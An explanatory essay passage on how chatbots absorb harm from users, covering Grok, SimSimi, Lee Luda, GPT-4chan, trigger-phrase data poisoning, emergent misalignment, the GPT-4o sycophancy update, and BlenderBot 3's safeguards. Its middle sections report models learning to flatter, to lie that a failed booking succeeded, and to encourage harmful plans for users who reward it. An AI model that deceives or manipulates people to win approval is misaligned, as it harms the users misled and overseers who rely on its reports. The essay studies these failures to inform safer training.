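A much better documented case of steering involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter). In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the software around the language model, not the model itself. For 16 hours, Grok had run on outdated instructions to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. When earlier posts in a thread were hateful, Grok replied in the same way.

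This is xAI's account of its own failure, and companies have reasons to prefer explanations that don't blame their main product. A model must also have been trained on such language before it can produce it when prompted. Still, the explanation is specific, and it shows that a model can behave much as Tay did without learning anything from the people it talks to.

The instruction to match the thread was in one respect a crude version of what advocates of normative competence want, since Grok was supposed to fit in with the people around it. But the instruction included no test of whether those people were a community with shared standards or just a few trolls. It also had Grok copy the thread's tone, whereas a learner that paid attention to sanctions might have noticed other users objecting.

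### SimSimi and its teachers

SimSimi, a chatbot that the Korean company ISMaker created in 2002, is the clearest example of a system that people teach how to reply, because learning from people is its main feature. Users can enter a sentence together with the answer they want, and SimSimi can then give that answer to others.

Thailand banned the chatbot SimSimi in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. Most Thai users would probably have agreed that a chatbot shouldn't swear at children, but criticising politicians may have broken the authorities' rules rather than any norm that users shared. In Brazil, where SimSimi was popular with children, people accused it in 2018 of sending children sexual language, bullying and death threats. Its developer suspended it there and conceded that it had recently had "a significant negative social impact".

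Replies taught by users are especially dangerous for private individuals. Thousands of people may teach SimSimi an answer to "Hello", so a rude answer is only one among many polite ones. But perhaps only one classmate ever teaches it what to say about a particular schoolgirl. If his answer is cruel, anyone who types her name will get it, because no one else has taught SimSimi anything about her.

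At least the developer can find a stored reply and delete it, as with the file of lessons that DeepSeek-V3.1 kept in Werewolf.

### Lee Luda and the people who never agreed to teach it

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and withdrew it in January 2021, after it made hostile remarks about minorities, including lesbians, and people began to suspect that it was revealing private information. Luda's remarks came mainly from conversations that took place before the chatbot existed, although newspapers compared it to Tay.

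Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, sets out the findings of South Korea's privacy regulator. (Iruda is another spelling of the chatbot's name.) Scatter Lab had two older apps, Textat and Science of Love, to which people gave their chats from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, for analysis. The company used these chats in two ways:

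1. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, which works out at more than 15,000 sentences each. It hadn't deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in them.
2. It filled a database with about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. When somebody wrote to Luda, the program picked one of these sentences and sent it.

A reply from Luda was something a real woman had once typed to somebody she knew, which probably explains both why the chatbot seemed so natural and why it went wrong. The women wrote their messages under the norms of private chats, but Luda used them in conversations where different norms applied. A joke or a sneer between friends or lovers can be an insult when a company's product sends it to the public. Even perfectly polite contributors wouldn't have solved this, because an endearment that is harmless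 from a girlfriend is out of place from a stranger.

The regulator announced on 28 April 2021 that it had found eight violations of the privacy law and imposed fines and penalties totalling 103.3 million won. Scatter Lab's privacy policies had mentioned "new service development", which the company took to cover Luda. The regulator disagreed, because people who simply logged in to have their chats analysed couldn't have foreseen that a chatbot would use them. Scatter Lab had also collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left. It had posted AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with 1,431 sentences that contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

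When a woman uploaded her chats to Scatter Lab to learn whether a man liked her, she also uploaded his messages, and he may never have heard of the company. Better wording on the login page wouldn't have obtained his consent. Any system that learns from group interactions has this problem, because the exchanges that best reveal a norm are those where several people react to one another.

About 300 people signed up for a collective lawsuit in January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised people's identities and that training the chatbot was scientific research, which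 would not have required consent. Scatter Lab has appealed.

### A model trained on a hostile community

The source of the abuse is clear in the case of GPT-4chan, a model made in 2022 by Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos. He took GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download, and fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism and extremism. The Washington Post had named the same board as a source of the trolls who went after Tay. Kilcher then let his model post on /pol/ without supervision. By his own count, his bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, more than a tenth of the board's total.

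GPT-4chan fitted in, and most users didn't realise they were arguing with a program. Some praised its posts, some tried to bait it, and others grew suspicious, partly because the board displays each poster's country and an unusual number of messages suddenly came from the Seychelles. Kilcher was pleased with how well the model had reproduced the board's mixture of offensiveness, nihilism and distrust.

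/pol/ has habits and tastes like any other community, and its members mock people who don't share them. A program that could post there without standing out had learned something about how members behave, so it would be odd to call the result a failure of learning, even though what the program learned was repellent. But Kilcher's experiment can't show whether it had any grasp of what members would punish.

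The model also scored better than the original GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. This may only be because training on distrustful text made it more likely to deny claims, and denial is often the right answer on that test. A developer who looked only at the score would have thought the training had improved the model.

The people on /pol/ hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and more than 300 experts signed a petition condemning the deployment. Hugging Face, where Kilcher had published the model, disabled access to it. The Instagram agent's questions, by contrast, each began with a disclosure that the agent was part of a research project.

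### Does bad behaviour average out?

Few developers would deliberately train on /pol/. More often, they hope that most of the public is decent and that decent behavior will outweigh abuse in the data, much as Orkin and Roy expected typical behavior to outweigh the antics in the Restaurant Game. This can fail even when most users are decent, because a minority of users can produce most of the data.

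Suppose 2 of every 100 users are hostile. The other 98 send one message each, while each hostile user sends 50. The hostile pair then supply 100 of the 198 messages, or 50.5%. In general, if a fraction h of the users is hostile and each of them sends k times as many messages as an ordinary user,

hostile share of messages = hk ÷ (hk + 1 − h)

With h at 2%, the share grows quickly as the hostile users become busier.

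| Messages per hostile user, for every one from an ordinary user | Hostile share of all messages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 16.9% |
| 50 | 50.5% |
| 200 | 80.3% |

The higher figures are plausible because trolls can automate their messages. Even a friendly community can be this lopsided. One of Cobot's 254 trainers gave nearly a fifth of the feedback.

Even if the hostile share stays at 2%, a model trained on the conversations isn't safe, because it doesn't average them. If 98 people rate a film 8 and two spiteful people rate it 0, the mean is 7.84, so the spiteful ratings barely change the result. Greetings and slurs can't be averaged this way. A model that has learned the mixture faithfully will produce a slur about 2% of the time, which at Tay's rate of posting would have been around 1,900 tweets in 16 hours. The Restaurant Game's diagram has a cut-off for rare behaviour, but a chatbot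 doesn't unless somebody adds one.

A determined attacker can do better still by targeting one narrow situation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes on text that included malicious documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every size they tried, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The extra clean text didn't dilute the attack because none of it contained the trigger, just as SimSimi's polite users hadn't talked about the schoolgirl. Gibberish is easier to teach than a new attitude, so 250 documents may not be enough to teach a norm, but clean text still wouldn't protect a model if it didn't cover the situation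 the attacker chose.

### When a few agents refuse to budge

A minority can also prevail during interaction, without any training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language models played a naming game. Two models at a time each picked a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model had access only to its own recent rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. Each group still settled on a single name as its convention.

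The researchers then added agents that always gave a different name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that name. The share needed ranged from about 2% to about 67%, depending on the model and on how strongly it favoured the existing name. Centola, Becker and colleagues had found a threshold of about 25% in similar games with people (*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, 2018).

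A simplified agent shows why there is a threshold. Suppose it uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. If 10% of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, the chance that at least three of the five partners used the new name is about 0.9%. If 30% is committed, the chance is about 16%. Tripling the minority makes a switch about 19 times as likely, and each agent that switches makes the new name more common. The committed agents win because they keep using the new name while the others adapt to their partners.

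The convention in this experiment lasted because each agent kept meeting others that followed it. Nobody retrained the models, and no single context held the convention. So in a population of agents that talk to one another, the effects of steering may outlast the conversation where it happened. Choosing a name is harmless, though, and a group with a norm against slurs could punish the committed agents for using them. The experiment doesn't show how many committed agents it would take to overturn a norm that others enforce.

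### How much abuse is there in multiplayer games?

Multiplayer games are an obvious place for AI systems to learn from people, since the games have many players, clear goals and constant talk. They also have a reputation for abuse, which surveys support. For *Hate Is No Game*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, surveyed Americans aged 10 to 45 who play games online. In 2023, 76% of the adults surveyed said they had been harassed in online multiplayer games in the previous six months.

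That figure describes people, but what matters for a learning system is the share of messages that are abusive. The two can differ greatly. Suppose only 0.7% of messages are abusive and a player sees 200 messages in the period a survey covers. If abuse is spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one abusive message is 1 − 0.993²⁰⁰, or about 75%. The survey result is therefore compatible with a game in which more than 99% of messages are harmless. Surveys also depend on what people remember and what they count as harassment, which can include actions without words, such as deliberately ruining somebody's game.

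Game companies have better data because they hold the logs. Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, found that about 1% of its players were consistently toxic and produced only around 5% of the toxic behaviour. Most of the rest came from ordinary players having a bad day (Maher, *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behaviour?*, 2016). These figures are old and come from one game, but they suggest that a system that learned from everyone except the consistent offenders would still encounter about 95% of the abuse.

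Abuse also spreads among players. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024) analysed data from *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III* provided by its publisher, Activision. They used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of exposure to abuse, since players who encounter it might already differ from those who don't. They found that exposure made players more likely to use similar language. One player's misbehaviour can therefore lead to another's, unlike most of the pranks in the Restaurant Game, which players came up with independently.

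Beres, Frommel and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't You Know That You're Toxic* that players often let abuse pass because they see it as a normal part of gaming, as banter, or as none of their business. An agent that learned from sanctions would see insults go unpunished and infer that the group accepts them. Some groups do accept them, but in others most members may privately dislike them, as with Bicchieri's unpopular norms, and the agent would have a hard time telling these groups apart by watching.

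### Can a little bad training spread?

In the cases so far, systems have produced harm similar to what people put in, such as slurs or a lie about Anna. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the harm can spread much further, an effect named after their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned politics, ethics or people.

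The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to someone who said they were bored. The original model never did this. The rate was far lower on a wider set of questions, so 20% isn't typical of everyday use.

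The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile. Since the code was identical, the first copy's hostility must have come from something like the character that its examples implied. Someone who secretly plants a security hole in a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, and a model trained on a great deal of writing about people can infer the rest of that character.

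*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, supports this explanation with evidence from inside a model. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in models with the problem. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it a "toxic persona". They also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The share at which the effect appeared ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the subject.

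These experiments trained models on the assistant's replies, so their results don't apply directly to toxic chat, even though two hostile users in a hundred could supply half the messages. In most chatbot logs the abuse comes from the users, and a developer who trains the model only on the chatbot's replies doesn't teach it to write the insults. The danger is greater if the model is trained to imitate the human lines, as it was in LIGHT, or if the logs contain many cases in which users had goaded the chatbot into joining in.

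A model's behaviour also depends on the sort of person its training examples suggest. Someone who swears among friends while losing a match seems different from someone who commits secret sabotage, and a model trained on such swearing might become coarse without becoming malicious. Persistent cruelty towards particular people is closer to what Betley and colleagues studied.

Emergent misalignment is a poor explanation of the older cases. Luda chose its replies from a database and SimSimi reused answers its users had supplied, so both could produce abuse without developing a character. GPT-4chan's training data was hostile throughout, which is enough to explain its hostility. The effect matters more for current assistants, which developers train to be helpful and which then learn from a narrow stream of user conversations. If such an assistant went wrong in this way, the first sign might be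 bad advice about money or medicine rather than rudeness, even in a conversation with somebody who had never been rude to it.

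## What can go wrong when users mean no harm?

Users can cause trouble without knowing it, unlike the trolls who targeted Tay. If enough people give a chatbot a thumbs-up for praising bad poems, a system trained on those ratings will learn to praise bad poems. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

A rating records how a person feels about an answer shortly after reading it. People usually like good answers, so the rating is useful. But it misleads when the truth is unwelcome, when bad advice causes harm later, or when the person can't check what the system did. A thumbs-down also doesn't show whether the chatbot was rude or gave accurate but unwelcome criticism of a poem.

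Cobot also adapted to what its few devoted trainers liked, but this did little harm because all it could do to please them was something like starting another roll call. A modern assistant that adapts in the same way could do more harm because it gives advice about medicines and marriages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

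OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

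OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The ratings are therefore a likely cause but perhaps not the only one. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

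The update had passed several checks before its release:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy as such, and OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it.

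The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped cause the problem. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on someone having anticipated the problem.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems of personality or honesty, even if the numbers look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. Other changes included a trial phase for volunteers and announcements of even subtle updates. In the shorter account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help where people come to regret advice they liked at first. It also promised more personalisation,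 which could help users who want frank criticism get it, but could equally give more praise to users who want it constantly.

### Do people really reward flattery?

Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggest that some users like answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) identifies conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chatbot may have undermined the person's ability to judge or decide for themselves. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-ups than conversations in general. They were rare among the 1.5 million conversations examined, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. The ratings don't show whether the same people would have liked a better answer even more.

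Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and found a more reassuring result. Participants first said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Then some chatted with an ordinary chatbot, some with one told to be more sycophantic, and the rest had no chat.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its sycophancy. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart.

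Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so a developer who trained on their ratings would have pushed the model away from extra flattery. But the less sycophantic chatbot also flattered them, so they may still want some. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of flattery people like best. The study's tasks also had little in common with asking a chatbot whether to leave one's husband, where a person may care much more about getting a particular answer.

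These are all averages. A developer could reasonably infer from most people's dislike of heavy flattery that training on everyone's ratings is safe, but only if the model treats everyone alike.

### Pleasing the few who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Language models played all of the users, and no real person took part. In the main experiments, the chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Training repeated four steps:

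1. The chatbot talks with the simulated users, who rate the conversations.
2. The researchers keep the conversations with the best and the worst ratings.
3. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.
4. The updated chatbot starts again with new conversations.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the conference version of the paper by Williams and colleagues includes some examples. A chef who had given up heroin after an overdose asked about taking a little before a food critic's visit, and the chatbot called it a great idea. It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine. When a restaurant's booking system failed, the chatbot told the customer that it had reserved the table. The customer couldn't see the error message, so the chatbot got a good rating for lying when it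 would have got a bad one for telling the truth.

In these first experiments, the chatbot could win over every simulated user this way. That is plausible for the failed booking, since no customer could see the error, but much less so for the chef, because many people in his position would want the chatbot to talk them out of it. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users in the therapy-like conversations reward good advice and only a small share reward encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the other users appropriate advice.

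This happens because a model can get more approval by treating the two groups differently. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, and the other 98% only to good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 98% thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. One that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest good advice gets 100%, so training favours it.

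The chatbot doesn't have to identify these people reliably. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, and 18 of them mention that they have nobody else to talk to, as do 10 of the other 980. If the chatbot gives harmful encouragement to everyone who mentions this, it gains 18 thumbs-ups and loses 10. Training would favour this crude rule too, although ten people who wanted good advice would also get harmful encouragement.

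A chatbot that manipulates only a few users is harder to notice than GPT-4o, which flattered so many people that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A company whose approval rate rose from 98% to 100% would probably be pleased. Williams and colleagues also ran their chatbots through standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, but the tests didn't include the kind of person the chatbots had learned to manipulate. The scores often barely changed, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they were no different from the original model's.

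The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

Second, they had another language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the several versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy-like conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still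 learned to give harmful advice from the borderline ones that remained.

Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It usually justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often openly willing to manipulate people for their supposed good. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may not reveal what drives a model's output, but it suggests that asking a model to think first won't make it reconsider.

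The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harm, but it can't show how many real people would do so, because the researchers invented the users. In one setting, which they call unrealistic, a user acts on the chatbot's advice, enjoys it and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The Claude ratings suggest that at least some real users approve of conversations that may be bad for them, so it isn't far-fetched that 2% of users would reward some kinds of harmful advice. The experiment is also limited by its models, which were small, with at most 27 billion weights, and are now old.

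### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

OpenAI has since withdrawn the 2025 update, and developers now test for sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. It was 18% when people argued with Claude and 9% when they didn't.

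Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people push back, and trained its next models on them. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written principles, so the reward didn't depend on whether a user was pleased. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran this evaluation itself, with its own model as the grader, and it acknowledges that too much changes between models to attribute the improvement specifically to the new training data.

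Models are much less reliable when someone keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was sure of something false and made a new argument after every reply, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions was based on factual errors, such as the belief that traffic lights weigh waiting cars, and another was based on stereotypes. They counted a model as giving in only if it stated the false claim as generally true.

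| Model | Factual errors, 5 turns | Factual errors, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for factual errors include 2 to 8 questions of the 100 on which the model didn't state the correct position in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own result. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to everyday use. Even after five turns, the figures for factual errors are high.

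If their written reasoning is a fair guide, the models often gave in while still holding the correct position. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, it contained that position in 50% to 89% of the analysed replies in which a model gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek called agreement a lie in its reasoning and planned to add a correction, but left it out of the reply. This is another case of knowing a norm without complying with it, here the norm of honesty.

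Newer models aren't always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models an average sycophancy score of 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in generation 2.5 and 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. But *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models reversed their positions less. Reversal rates for its 17 models ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the much smaller Mistral-7B.

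Part of the confusion comes from measuring sycophancy with a single number. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven leading models short stories and asked whether what somebody did was wrong. They then added one line of disagreement, asked again, and compared the answers with those from the same conversation without that line. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often, but a mild challenge that didn't state an opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively. Across models, the effect of one kind of pressure barely predicted the effect of the other.

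The effects were nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers varied than on stories where it always gave the same answer. A model that encounters an unfamiliar local custom will presumably be unsure of it, so it may adopt whatever the first confident person tells it.

But a system shouldn't resist all pressure. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers in Huang and Zhang's moral stories, which is good if its first answers were right. But a newcomer who has just walked to the front of a bakery queue should back down when a customer objects. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. A system that learns from people has to behave like the first model, and simply counting changed answers isn't enough to distinguish the two. Too little agreement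 can also be a fault. Anthropic describes sycophancy as markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5, but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses.

### Does a group correct the flattery?

Nearly all of this concerns one person talking to one chatbot. Anthropic thinks hearing only one side of a story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral about relationships. If both partners were in the conversation, the chatbot couldn't tell each that the other was to blame. A system that learned from groups might therefore flatter less.

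Suppose Mia and Tom disagree about who should do the dishes. Each rates the AI's reply 1 if it takes their side, 0.6 if it is fair, and 0 if it takes the other person's side. The table shows the average rating in several situations.

| Who rates the reply | Reply that takes a side | Fair reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mia and Tom in separate chats, each told they are right | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mia and Tom in the same chat | 0.5 | 0.6 |
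| Mia and Tom in the same chat, with Mia rating five times as often | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| Five flatmates, four of whom agree with Mia | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Five flatmates who all blame a sixth, who isn't in the chat | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The first two rows support using groups, because an AI that is rewarded for taking sides in separate chats is rewarded for fairness in a shared one. The shared chat helps because people with different interests judge the same reply. The GPT-4o trial showed that adding up many private ratings doesn't have this effect. Most people like being told that they are right, so their ratings all err in the same direction. The shared chat also has to be the only channel. Cicero could mislead England about its plans with Germany because it wrote to each of them privately.

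Pooling ratings has one advantage, which Williams and colleagues point out in discussing paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can use only tricks that work on most raters. In a group chat, it would be able to tell who was present and could learn whose approval was easiest to win.

The other rows of the table show how a group can make things worse. If the majority is large enough, or one member reacts far more often than the rest, taking their side scores higher than being fair. Counting each person once would fix the second problem but not the first. The group's ratings also don't protect the absent flatmate or any other outsider, because outsiders don't rate the replies. Even the second row is less reassuring than it seems, since "you both have a point" might please Mia and Tom as much as a fair answer while helping neither.

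Language models tend to go along with majorities. In a test by Weng and colleagues, described in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models saw other agents' answers before giving their own. All eleven models conformed to some extent, though larger ones were more independent. As in Tang and colleagues' conversations, models can yield without being convinced. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. Models are also more likely to adopt wrong answers from agents that resemble them, according to research summarised in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), and they favour their own group over outsiders even when researchers assign the groups.

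Conformity also removes much of the benefit of having several judges. If three people each judge a reply correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but this falls to 80% if two of them copy the first. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) reports such a failure among AI reviewers exposed to the same social cue. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people also gave up correct judgments under group pressure, and Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues showed in 2011 that social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

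No published experiment appears to test whether groups of real users make an assistant less sycophantic. The studies of conformity among models use artificial peers, and Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,500 participants each talked to the chatbot alone. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, but gave no results.

Such an experiment could be fairly simple. Researchers could bring together people who disagree and have each rate an assistant's replies, first privately and then in front of the others. They could then train one copy of a model on the private ratings and another on the public ones, and ask outsiders to judge which copy gives fairer answers. Some of the disputes should involve someone who isn't there, since a model that has only learned to please the people in the room would do worst on those.

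## Which safeguards keep the useful lessons and drop the harmful ones?

A developer who trains a chatbot on its users' conversations can add safeguards when choosing whose messages to learn from, deciding which messages to keep, setting how far the new data can change the model, and testing the result before release. Meta added safeguards at all four stages with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the public in August 2022. Meta published the results in unusual detail, so BlenderBot 3 is a better example than Tay of what happens when a company tries to learn from the public carefully.

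### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 175 billion weights that could search the internet and keep notes on what a user had told it. Adults in the United States could talk to it on a website. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they first had to acknowledge that it might say untrue or offensive things and agree not to deliberately provoke it into doing so. They could also untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data, an option not given to the people whose chats were used to build Lee Luda.

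Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, a menu asked whether the reply was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad in some other way. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. A classifier and a keyword filter also checked every message from the user and the chatbot, and if a message looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

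Meta trained BlenderBot 3 in large batches, so the model didn't change while people were talking to it. The paper explains this in a footnote, although its title says that the model "continually learns".

Meta's chatbot still gave offensive replies within days. Bloomberg's *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that it was claiming Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, and compared it to Tay. Hearing (2022) described similar behaviour in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. Meyer (2022) wrote in Fortune that Meta defended the demo. Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" but argued that researchers need public trials to build robust chatbots.

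The comparison with Tay is partly misleading because Meta hadn't yet retrained BlenderBot 3 on anyone's conversations, so the public can't have changed its weights. The remarks must have come from its original training text, from web pages it found, or from users steering it within a conversation. Batch training prevents a crowd from retraining a chatbot over a weekend, but it doesn't change what the model could already say at launch.

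Pineau also reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate, or fewer than 300. In a trial before the launch, the rate had been 0.16%, and 0.04% for a much smaller version of the model. These rates count only complaints, so they could understate the problem. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later had paid raters judge a sample of the conversations from the first 15 weeks. Users had flagged about 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, while the raters judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. If that rate held for all 2.8 million replies in the period, about 30,000 were inappropriate, and users reported fewer than one in ten of them.

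The flags users did give were unreliable too. Raters thought 46% of the replies flagged as inappropriate were good. Some of these flags may have been malicious or accidental, but others probably came from people with different standards. A developer who relied on the button alone would miss most violations and learn from many doubtful flags.

### Who may teach?

Using a classifier, Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users attacked it or sent it toxic messages. Raters judged 23% of the human messages in those users' conversations inappropriate, compared with about 5% in the rest. The small group that Meta had recruited through adverts before the launch behaved much better. Xu and colleagues think media attention was one reason for the difference, so a quiet trial can give a developer a false idea of who will use the system later.

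Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for a way to learn from a public that includes both "helpers" and "trolls". Their idea is that trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, so a user's other messages help to show whether to trust this one. Users in their main tests submit messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a program has to learn the difference from them. The most successful method works like this:

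1. Divide the messages into several parts. Train a classifier on all the parts but one, and have it judge the messages in the part left out. Repeat this until it has judged every message.
2. Compare these judgments with the labels that users gave.
3. Remove everything from users whose labels disagree with the classifier too often.
4. Among the remaining users, remove individual messages whose labels disagree with it.
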